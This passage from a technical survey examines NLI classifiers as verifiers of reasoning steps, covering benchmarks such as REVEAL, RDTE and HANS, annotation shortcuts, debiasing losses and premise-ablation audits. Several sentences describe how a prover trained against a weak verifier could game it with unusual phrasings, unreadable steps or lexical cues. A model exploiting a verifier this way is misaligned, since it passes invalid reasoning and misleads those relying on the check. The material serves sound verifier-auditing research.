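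Lai and colleagues also trained several neural networks of the time. One that took the joined captions as input and was trained only on SNLI correctly labelled 86% of the entailed conclusions but only 8% of the neutral ones. Adding 8,000 multi-premise training items raised its accuracy on neutral conclusions to 41%. With both kinds of training data, the best network that took joined captions labelled 64% of items correctly, compared with 60% for a network that processed each caption separately and added up the results.

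The dataset is an imperfect model of a proof. Its captions are overlapping descriptions of one scene, so a reader combines hints from them, whereas each premise of a good proof step adds information the others lack. The neutral label is also unreliable, because on average only 42% of individual judgments agreed with it.

### Several premises are not always the problem

Later tests suggest that an NLI classifier can handle several short premises if the inference is simple. In *Minds versus Machines*, Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) combined ten datasets, most of them with multi-sentence premises. Some were existing NLI collections. Others came from reading-comprehension questions, which they turned into statements, or from written explanations of answers. They tested people and models on 100 items from each dataset. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the datasets and the average for all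 ten.

| | FEVER | Entailer steps | CosmosQA | RACE | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on NLI data | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Entailer (11 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

RoBERTa beat GPT-4 on FEVER, which tests factual claims against evidence, and on the science steps that Tafjord and colleagues collected for Entailer. The science steps have several premises, so the number of premises cannot by itself explain RoBERTa's low scores elsewhere. CosmosQA and RACE have longer passages, and CosmosQA often requires common-sense knowledge that the passage doesn't state. The samples of 100 are small, though, and GPT-4's score on the Entailer steps rose from 0.80 to 0.86 when the researchers used all the available items.

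A suitable training method can close much of the gap. Sanyal and colleagues trained Flan-T5-xxl, an open model, on three of the ten datasets to score the better-supported of two conclusions higher, rather than to label each conclusion separately. It averaged 0.78 on the full benchmark, against 0.79 for GPT-4. Ranking helped most on CosmosQA, where it scored 0.83, compared with 0.66 for ordinary classification. Wrong answers to CosmosQA questions are often only less plausible than the right one, so training the model to label them unsupported may teach it a poor boundary between supported and unsupported conclusions.

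Extra links in a chain also seem to lower scores only slightly. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) tests models on HoVer, a set of claims whose evidence is spread over several documents. A DeBERTa classifier that does not explicitly link the evidence scored 72.9% on claims with two links and 70.3% on claims with four. CO-GAT, a model designed to combine evidence, scored about five points higher on both, at 77.9% and 75.1%, so its advantage did not grow with the extra links.

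*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with general language models on claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. MiniCheck's macro-F1 was 81.2, compared with 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models when prompts contained no worked examples. MiniCheck trailed most clearly on HoVer and another dataset that requires complex reasoning. Training it on synthetic claims that combine several facts improved its results on those two datasets without making it worse on the others.

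Small differences in such tables deserve caution. Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of their 1,749 labels were wrong and another 9.1% were debatable. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable items, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth.

Lei and colleagues generate training examples in which the claim depends on several facts at once. Their program picks three or four connected relations from a document, and a language model writes a claim that uses all of them. To make an unsupported example, the language model removes one of those relations from the document and leaves the claim unchanged. The classifier then has to detect that a relation is missing from an otherwise relevant text.

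### One classifier, two tasks

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, tested the same NLI classifier on checking steps against evidence and on judging whether steps follow from earlier ones. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers written by three language models. The questions cover general knowledge, sports and rough numerical estimates. Five annotators judged each answer, and the researchers set aside answers with too little agreement.

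The annotators first decided whether a step introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs. For inferences, they assumed the stated facts were true and asked whether the step followed from the question and the earlier steps. In one invalid answer, the premises are that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and the conclusion is that a black widow would have use for peaches.

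The classifier was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on SNLI, MNLI and three other collections, including two for checking claims against evidence. It had a macro-F1 of 88.4 on matching a step to a Wikipedia paragraph, the best of the six systems tested. PaLM 2-L, a large general model from Google, came second with 85.9.

The classifier came last on inferences from earlier steps, with 47.3, and PaLM 2-L came first, with 77.6. A verifier that accepted every step would have scored about 44. The table shows how differently the models failed. Its last two columns are estimates, calculated from the F1 scores and the ratio of 80 valid steps to 20 invalid ones that Jacovi and colleagues give.

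| Model | F1, valid steps | F1, invalid steps | Valid steps rejected, of 80 | Invalid steps accepted, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 NLI classifier | 57.6 | 37.1 | 46 | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 8 | 15 |
| Flan-PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 90.2 | 47.1 | 4 | 13 |
| PaLM 2-L | 90.3 | 64.9 | 9 | 6 |

The NLI classifier rejected more than half of the valid steps but accepted far fewer invalid ones than GPT-3, which had a better overall score. A verifier can therefore be weak without being lenient. Training a prover against a harsh verifier may still be unsafe, because when few valid steps pass, the prover has a stronger incentive to find unusual phrasings that the verifier accepts.

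Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logical structures. That is plausible, but the two tasks differed in several ways. Factual claims were checked against an encyclopedia paragraph, while logical inferences were checked against earlier steps, which were short sentences in the style of a language model. The logical inferences also often involved arithmetic or comparisons, and many needed more than one premise.

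The input may also have lacked necessary context. One question in the style of the dataset asks whether it is plausible that Yoan Moncada "beat the buzzer". The answer says that he is a baseball player and that beating the buzzer is part of basketball, then concludes, "So the answer is no." No one can judge that last step without the question. The published prompt for the general language models gives only the earlier steps as the premise. If the T5 classifier received the same input, some of its rejections were reasonable.

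Researchers could separate these causes by changing one feature at a time, for example by writing the same facts first as one sentence and then as two. REVEAL has no such matched examples, so the low score for inference on REVEAL does not measure how much the extra premises hurt performance.

### A stricter standard for sufficient premises

Weir and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 arguments from ChatGPT and GPT-4 to form a dataset called RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment). Each argument proposes two or three premises for a given conclusion. Some conclusions come from ARC, a set of school science questions, and the rest from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia.

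The rubric adapts three criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument:

- Relevance: whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the conclusion. That birds have wings is more relevant to whether they can fly than that the earth has oxygen.
- Acceptability: whether a premise is true, or at least something the audience would accept.
- Sufficiency: whether the premises together supply all the grounds needed to make the conclusion reasonable to believe.

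Annotators rated each criterion from 1 to 5, and a step counts as valid if its sufficiency score is 4 or 5. A score of 4 allows a small gap that a ten-year-old would fill in, or an unnecessary third premise when two are enough. Any logical error limits the score to 2.

In one argument, the conclusion is that the film *Remedy* featured Frank Vincent, an actor known for *The Sopranos* and several mob movies by Ralph De Vito. The premises are that Vincent appeared in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies, and that De Vito directed several mob movies. The premises don't establish that Vincent's mob movies were the ones De Vito directed, so the annotators gave the argument a 3. It has the same fault as the mismatched sheds, and every premise shares words with the conclusion.

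Only 27% of the arguments scored 4 or 5. Nearly half contained an irrelevant premise, and more than a third contained a redundant one. These arguments came from a program's search for proofs, including attempts to support wrong answers, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how often the same models reason badly in ordinary use. It is a reasonable guide to the quality of the steps a verifier has to check when a prover tries many possible steps.

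Weir and colleagues measured the verifiers with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

A verifier with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 has the same F1 score, 0.53, as one with precision 0.4 and recall 0.8, but their F0.5 scores are 0.67 and 0.44. The researchers chose F0.5 because accepting an invalid step usually does more harm than losing a valid one. An invalid step sends the proof search down a useless branch and can spread errors through the proof. The table shows the scores as percentages.

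| Verifier | Science: precision / recall | Science: F0.5 | HotpotQA: precision / recall | HotpotQA: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf NLI classifier | 42 / 68 | 45 | 39 / 85 | 44 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric and examples | 55 / 90 | 59 | 49 / 74 | 53 |

Accepting every argument would score about 32, and the NLI classifier did only slightly better. More than half of the arguments it accepted were invalid. If 27% of the arguments in each domain are valid, it accepted about 35% of the invalid science arguments and 49% of the invalid HotpotQA ones. GPT-4 accepted just under 30% in both.

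The NLI classifier was therefore fairly lenient here, while the T5 classifier in REVEAL was harsh. They are different models, and the one Weir and colleagues used was trained on about 600 datasets, including some science questions that require combining two facts. Neither result generalizes to NLI classifiers as a group, so a developer has to measure how often the verifier accepts invalid steps and how often it rejects valid ones, on the steps it will score.

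The labels also differ from validity as the term is used for proof steps. In the science part, an argument with a false premise normally gets a rating below 4, even if the conclusion would follow from it, so a classifier that correctly ignored the falsehood would lose points. This can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the classifier did about equally badly on the HotpotQA part, where the annotators did not rate factual truth.

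The strict rubric and the shortage of valid arguments make the scores look worse. Annotators judged most arguments valid in BaRDa, a set drawn from earlier collections. On that set, the same NLI classifier had an F0.5 of 79 and GPT-4 had 83. A developer who tested only on BaRDa would think the classifier nearly as good as GPT-4.

### What newer models achieve

The language models behind these scores are old. The GPT-4 version tested on RDTE dates from June 2023, and the GPT-3 and PaLM models in REVEAL are no newer. Current models would probably do much better, but there seems to be no published rerun of RDTE or of REVEAL's inference task. Lei and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both use REVEAL, but only to check statements against documents, the task on which the NLI classifier already did well.

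Pham, Le and Luu (2026) provide the closest recent measurement in *GRACE*. They collected reasoning from ten language models and had people label 2,044 steps for testing. The grounding part of the data covers questions whose answers combine facts from several passages, and the inference part covers logic questions from standardized exams. The table gives F1 for deciding whether each step is faithful to the text, averaged over the two datasets in each part.

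| Model | Grounding | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on GRACE | 77.3 | 65.1 |

The scores are not comparable with those for REVEAL, because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose answers on which three language-model judges disagreed. Stronger models have also come out since. But the small model's results show a similar pattern to the T5 classifier's. After training, it came within about two points of Gemini on grounding but remained more than 18 points behind on inference. Its training set included nearly 30,000 labelled steps from both parts of the benchmark, so a lack of inference examples does not fully explain the gap on inference. Pham and colleagues did not test a conventional NLI classifier.

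## Shortcuts learned from the training data

Crowd workers wrote the conclusions in SNLI and MNLI to fit given labels. They had good reason to work quickly, and many used the same few tricks, which left patterns of wording that predict the label. A classifier that learns these patterns can score well on other pairs from the same source without working out whether the conclusion follows from the premise. When used to verify reasoning steps, it may pass an invalid step that is worded like the entailed conclusions in its training data.

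### How writing habits became cues

One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailed conclusion was that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one was that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she is not taking money for any of them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found the same habits throughout the corpus:

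- Entailment: Workers made the caption vaguer. They turned a dog into an animal and a guitar into an instrument, left out people's gender, and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least".
- Neutral: They added a plausible detail, such as a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad".
- Contradiction: They used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo.

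The instructions probably encouraged this, because their sample entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", which both became strong signs of entailment in SNLI.

Workers also copied from the caption they were given, because the easiest way to write another true caption is to delete words from it. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed conclusions contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of conclusions with the other two labels. Deleting words also shortens a sentence, so length became a cue too.

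### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well these habits predict the label by training a simple classifier that saw only the conclusion and counted its words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network. The table compares both studies' results with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

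| Dataset | Majority baseline | Word counts, conclusion only | Neural network, conclusion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their network on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. It scored 42.4% on the four-caption dataset of Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, the same as the baseline. The conclusions in that dataset came from existing captions, and people labelled them afterwards, so nobody had worded them to fit a label.

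The SNLI test is much easier than it looks, since a program can answer two-thirds of it correctly without reading a premise. These results don't show that a classifier given both the premise and the conclusion relies on the same cues. A correct guess from the conclusion alone also doesn't always indicate a flaw in the data. In one of the ten datasets, the network correctly judged that some experts were sentient and that a campaign was not, which only takes general knowledge.

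Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the conclusion-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. One of the best classifiers of the time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the stronger classifier used the cues, but the easy pairs may also be easier for legitimate reasons, such as "animal" being a more general term than "dog".

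Editing a cue out of the text is a more direct test. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and kept ten that predicted a label. They rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and checked whether the classifier became less confident in the label the pattern predicts. BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the conclusion, even though it raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data. A developer therefore has to test the verifier itself as well as its training data.

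### Copied words and the HANS test

A classifier given only the conclusion can't detect copying, because that requires comparing the conclusion with the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for this, called HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three rules of thumb that a classifier might learn instead of entailment.

| Heuristic | What it assumes a premise entails | Invalid inference it accepts |
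|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor, so the doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken string of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced, so the actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran, so the artist slept. |

The MNLI training set favors the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever the conclusion uses only the premise's words. Of the pairs that fit this description, 2,158 are entailed and just 261 are not. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the conclusion doesn't, so a classifier could treat those as a separate pattern and keep using the shortcut for other pairs.

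McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five valid and five invalid, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, such as an actor paying a doctor or a doctor paying an actor, so a classifier can't use plausibility to tell valid examples from invalid ones. A classifier that follows the heuristics should label every example valid, including the half that are invalid.

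BERT, trained on MNLI, came close to that. It scored 84% on the MNLI test, but its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on the correct answer:

| Heuristic | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50%. As a step verifier, this classifier would have a false-acceptance rate between 84% and 96% on such sentences. When the conclusion only swapped the subject and the object, it accepted every invalid example. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were right about equally often on valid and invalid examples (75% and 77%), so they were evidently not following the heuristics. Three linguists averaged 97%.

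### Later and larger models

These HANS results are from 2019, and better-trained models have improved on them. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained several models on MNLI with two training programs. Depending on the program, the smaller version of BERT had an overall accuracy on HANS of 54% or 69%, the larger version of BERT 72% or 78%, and the larger version of RoBERTa 80% or 82%.

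Overall accuracy makes a verifier look safer than it is. If half the test examples are invalid and a classifier gets nearly all the valid ones right, 80% overall accuracy means it accepts about 40% of the invalid ones. Progress has also been uneven. The baseline classifiers in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples, although only half are entailed, so they accepted at least 89% of the invalid ones.

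Bhargava and colleagues also found that their classifiers tended to predict entailment when uncertain. They took training pairs on which a model had low confidence and inserted, deleted or changed characters in 30% of the important words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on the entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on the contradictions. This is likely because some words still matched and the models could recognize little else. A prover could benefit from this by writing steps that are hard to read.

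Large language models that answer from a prompt haven't had the same training on MNLI, but they can still get many labels right from incomplete text. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI when the nouns were missing, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. The models may have fairly inferred some labels from the remaining words, and they may have seen the test before. On ANLI, a harder dataset that people wrote to fool classifiers, the figures were 26% and 25%.

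According to *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), large models also have their own shortcut of relying too much on whether they remember the conclusion as true. This would let through steps like the Grand Canyon argument described earlier, which has a true conclusion but insufficient premises.

### What the cues let through in a proof

The table gives an invalid proof step for each of the main cues.

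| Cue | Premises | Invalid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No negation word | The shop closes on Sundays. Today is Sunday. | The shop is open today. |
| Vague wording | Forty patients took the new drug. The drug is a tablet. | The drug helped at least some of the patients. |
| Premises' words in the wrong roles | The virus infects the bacterium. The bacterium produces the toxin. | The virus produces the toxin. |
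| Copied string of words | The pump next to the valve leaked. A leak lowers the pressure. | The valve leaked. |
| Copied clause | If the seal is broken, the sample is contaminated. The sample is in the freezer. | The sample is contaminated. |

The first step benefits only from the absence of a warning sign. Negation words mostly cause false rejections, because they lower the entailment score of valid conclusions such as "a gecko is not warm-blooded". A prover rewarded by such a verifier would tend to avoid negative statements, whether or not they were true. (How well classifiers handle the logic of negation is a separate question.)

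The other four cues are more dangerous because a prover can easily add them to almost any step, for example by inserting "at least some" or reusing the premises' words. The verifier's designer can't simply penalize overlap, since valid steps reuse words too. In the earlier example about light and mirrors, nearly every word of the conclusion comes from the premises.

The contaminated sample is probably the most serious case, because proofs constantly apply general rules. A verifier that accepts the second half of an "if" sentence without checking that the first half holds would let a prover derive the consequence of any rule it can cite. BERT got none of the HANS examples of this kind right. The invalid steps that Yang and colleagues made for NLProofS should help, since deleting a premise often leaves a rule with no support for its condition.

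### Training data written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to write training examples, including labelled reasoning steps, but these examples also contain patterns that give away the label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and had each write conclusions for a third of the training captions. A BERT classifier that saw only the conclusions got 86% to 96% of the labels right, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

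The models' wording was far more repetitive than people's. GPT-4's most common way to contradict a caption was to write that someone was swimming, and the word "swimming" appears in about a third of its contradictions. A simple classifier using only ten words labeled more than 60% of each model's conclusions correctly, but it barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The cues also carried over between datasets. A classifier trained on only the conclusions in SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's conclusions, higher than on SNLI itself.

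Many of the labels were wrong as well. Proebsting and Poliak checked 100 conclusions labeled as entailed from each source and agreed with the label for 84 of GPT-4's, 73 of Llama's and 70 of Mistral's, compared with 87 of SNLI's. A verifier trained on such data would learn to accept some invalid steps because they were wrongly labeled as entailed.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found less cause for concern about copied words. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on MNLI, used it to write 1.8 million new pairs, and trained classifiers on samples of them. In the new data, 3.9% of entailed conclusions used only words from the premise, up from 1.6% in MNLI. The share also roughly doubled for the other labels, so overlap predicted entailment only slightly better than before. Training on the new pairs did not consistently lower HANS scores, although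 training on more of the original data usually worked better. When Zhang and Pavlick selected pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on invalid examples with overlap fell towards zero.

The two results are compatible, because one concerns the wording of the conclusion and the other its overlap with the premise. For synthetic proof steps, the source of the invalid examples matters most. If a language model writes faulty conclusions or inserts errors, as in the training data for SAFE, the errors may share a style that the verifier learns to recognize. Lei and colleagues avoid this by editing the document instead of the claim. Developers can check labelled steps for such cues by training a classifier on the conclusions alone and comparing its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

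### Changing the loss

Researchers have tried to make classifiers less dependent on cues by changing what they learn from each example. One method is product-of-experts training. It starts with a deliberately weak model that sees only the cues, for instance only the conclusion. During training, the program multiplies this model's probabilities by the main classifier's and rescales them to add up to 1:

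$$p(y) = \frac{p_{\text{main}}(y)\,p_{\text{cue}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{main}}(y')\,p_{\text{cue}}(y')}$$

Suppose the conclusion is "Nobody in the room is sleeping", and the cue model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main classifier is undecided, the product equals the cue model's output. When the correct label is contradiction, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.1, so the example changes the main classifier little. But if the premise is "Everyone in the room is awake", the correct label is entailment and the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3. The main classifier therefore learns mostly from examples that the cue model gets wrong. After training, the developer discards the cue model.

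Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses the name for a simpler method that doesn't multiply any predictions. It gives each training example $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\lambda} + \varepsilon},$$

where $c_i$ is the highest probability that a conclusion-only model gives to any label, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. An example with $c_i = 0.38$ gets about 3.7 times the weight of one with $c_i = 0.91$. The weight is the same whether the conclusion-only model is right or wrong. The method therefore plays down the example about the waking people, which is exactly the kind that could correct the cue.

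Mathew's classifier scored 89.1% on SNLI, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training, and its agreement with the conclusion-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This drop is weak evidence that the classifier relies less on cues, because even a perfect classifier would agree with the conclusion-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew also gives the conclusion-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. On 150 examples with negation and high word overlap, the classifier's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples.

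In a better test, Ravuru and Srivastava combined BERT with a cue model whose only input was which of their surface patterns were present. Average accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, with little loss on MNLI. Accuracy on the invalid lexical-overlap examples rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but on the invalid subsequence examples it rose only from 1.4% to 15.3%. The classifier relied less on some known cues but had not become good at inference in general. It scored between 23% and 30% on the three parts of ANLI, where guessing would score about 33%.

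Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained models to predict the premise from the conclusion and the label, which makes it harder to ignore the premise. These models did better than an ordinary classifier on 9 of 12 other NLI datasets.

### Adding counterexamples

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting examples that contain a cue can create a new cue. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Adding examples in which the cue suggests the wrong label avoids this problem.

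McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. To test whether BERT had only memorized the templates, they repeated the training with some sentence types left out, with mixed results. In one run they left out valid steps from passive sentences, such as "the authors were supported by the tourists, so the tourists supported the authors", but kept some invalid ones. BERT then rejected every valid passive example, although it had accepted them all before the extra training. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". On a separate test of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added examples raised accuracy on invalid pairs by 45 points for short sentences and 7 points for long ones.

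A much smaller addition to the training data can also work. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "not entailed". Adding 1,215 such pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the invalid lexical-overlap examples in HANS from 28% to 73% and left its MNLI score unchanged. Shuffling the words at random didn't help.

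Accuracy also improved on sentence types that were not in the added data. On invalid examples with prepositional phrases, such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors, so the doctors saw the manager", it rose from 41% to 89%. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already represented who did what to whom, and that training on MNLI had done too little to make it use that information. This explanation doesn't cover every construction, since accuracy rose only modestly on the subsequence examples and reached just 13% on invalid passives. Passives are common in scientific writing, so a verifier repaired this way could still accept the step from "the enzyme was blocked by the drug" to "the enzyme blocked the drug".

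## Testing whether the verifier reads the premises

HANS and similar tests use sentences that researchers wrote to expose cues they already knew about. A developer can also audit a verifier on the steps it will score, by changing the premises and keeping the conclusion the same. If the score stays high after the developer removes a premise the step needs, the verifier is relying on something other than that premise.

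### The audit

This technique is called premise ablation. The developer takes steps that people judged valid and that the verifier accepts, then scores several versions of each. The table shows the versions of the step from the belt-buckle proof, all of which have the conclusion "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic".

| Version | Premises | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Full step | A belt buckle is made of metal. Metal is sometimes magnetic. | Yes |
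| First premise removed | Metal is sometimes magnetic. | No |
| Second premise removed | A belt buckle is made of metal. | No |
| All premises removed | (none) | No |
| First premise swapped for an unrelated one with similar wording | A belt buckle is made by hand. Metal is sometimes magnetic. | No |
| First premise altered so that the inference fails | A belt buckle is made of plastic. Metal is sometimes magnetic. | No |

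The answers assume a reader who uses only the stated premises. A complete audit also swaps and alters the second premise, so a two-premise step gets eight scores.

The test needs to swap premises for other ones, not just remove them, because a verifier such as the one in NLProofS may react only to the number of premises, which a swap keeps the same. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) give another reason to swap in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*: classifiers train on complete pairs, so their output for a conclusion with no premise may only reflect how unusual the input is.

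Two measures summarize the results. Let $v(P, c)$ be the score of conclusion $c$ given premises $P$. For $n$ steps, where step $i$ needs premise $p_i$, the average score drop is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[v(P_i, c_i) - v(P_i \setminus p_i,\, c_i)\big],$$

where $P_i \setminus p_i$ means the premises without $p_i$. The other measure is the share of steps that still pass after the necessary premise is gone. This is the false-acceptance rate for steps with a missing premise.

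The size of the score drop and the share of steps still accepted can lead to different conclusions. With a threshold of 0.5, a step whose score falls from 0.96 to 0.60 has a large drop but still passes, while one that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 has a tiny drop and fails. The share still accepted matters more when the verifier is used as a filter. If the score is a training reward, the size of the drop matters too, because it is the reward a prover loses by leaving the premise out.

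The developer should also remove some premises the step does not need. The score should then stay the same or rise. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports that a language model checked reasoning more accurately on many datasets when its prompt left out irrelevant premises.

### Three explanations for one score

Suppose a verifier gives the belt-buckle step these scores, which are made up:

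| Version | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full step | 0.96 | |
| Without the first premise | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Without the second premise | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Without any premises | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The average drop for removing one premise is 0.34, which looks reasonable, but the step still passes without the first premise. There are three possible explanations:

- The verifier ignored the first premise. The second premise shares the words "sometimes magnetic" with the conclusion, and that may have been enough.
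- The first premise was redundant, because the remaining text already supports the conclusion. This often happens when two premises repeat the same fact.
- The model supplied the premise itself, having learned from its pretraining text that belt buckles are made of metal.

A verifier should disregard a premise only if it is redundant. Whether it should supply a missing premise is harder to judge. NLI lets readers use common knowledge, but a verifier that supplies missing premises will also pass a step that relies on an unstated premise the model wrongly takes to be true.

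Human labels can rule out redundancy if annotators judge whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining text alone. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) has suitable categories: valid arguments that need every premise, valid arguments with redundant premises, and arguments that lack a plausible premise. If a step can be translated into logic, a solver can do the labelling. In one example from *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), a step concludes that a product called LG34 is discounted because it is a lab monitor and every lab monitor is discounted. Without the first premise, the solver finds that the conclusion no longer follows. That method also rechecks failed steps against all the premises of the problem, which shows whether the missing fact was available elsewhere.

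Replacing a real object's name with an invented one helps show whether the verifier fills in a missing premise from what it has learned or ignores the premise altogether. A model can't have learned what a "dax" is made of. If "Metal is sometimes magnetic, so a dax is sometimes magnetic" scores 0.30, the verifier probably scored the original step using what it had learned about belt buckles. If it scores 0.93, the verifier ignored the premise.

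Counterfactual premises show whether the verifier follows the text when it contradicts common knowledge. If the verifier still gives 0.93 when the buckle is made of plastic, it has either ignored the premise or given more weight to common knowledge. The reverse case is a valid step with a false premise, such as the six-legged rabbit. The data Tafjord and colleagues collected has separate labels for truth and validity, and should contain more of these steps.

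Such a step may also score low because some models do worse on any argument with an unbelievable premise. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of premises and asked which conclusion followed, if any. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B answered 91% of the problems correctly when the general rule agreed with common sense and 73% when it contradicted it. GPT-4 answered 100% and 92% correctly. An audit therefore needs both invented names and counterfactual premises.

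### Uninformative, unrelated and edited premises

Researchers have run parts of this audit on ordinary NLI classifiers. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every premise in two small samples from SNLI with "Something is happening". One sample had 276 easy conclusions, whose labels a conclusion-only classifier can guess, and the other had 285 hard ones. A RoBERTa classifier still gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy conclusions and 28.1% of the hard ones, compared with 98.9% and 83.1% with the real premises.

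The difference between the easy and hard conclusions overstates how much the classifier relies on the conclusion alone, which is what Ignatev and colleagues use it to measure. Almost nothing follows from "Something is happening", so the right answer is nearly always neutral. The accuracies they report for each label imply that 32% of the easy conclusions and 25% of the hard ones were originally neutral. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would therefore score about 7 points higher on the easy conclusions. The remaining 16 points are more than chance would explain in samples of this size, so the classifier did use cues in the conclusions. The results do not show how often it wrongly predicted entailment, which developers of step verifiers need to know.

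Elazar and colleagues took pairs that a classifier had labelled as entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. The twelve classifiers trained on MNLI changed their answers for between 47% and 82% of the pairs. On RTE, an older dataset with only the labels "entailed" and "not entailed", the rate was at least 97%. The RTE figure is more relevant to a verifier because it counts only entailments. Some of the unchanged answers on MNLI must be contradictions, and a verifier would reject those steps anyway.

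Random premises also make the test easy. Elazar and colleagues point out that a classifier could score almost perfectly by relying on shared words, since a random premise shares few words with the conclusion. They left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that only 70% of the swapped pairs they inspected were neutral. Swapping in premises with similar wording makes the test harder, but these premises are also more likely to entail or contradict the conclusion by accident, so people have to check them.

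In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited 300 SNLI premises by hand so that the correct label changed, choosing pairs that were likely to contain cues. In one pair, the conclusion is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a green field in the original premise and on an ox in the Sahara in the edited one.

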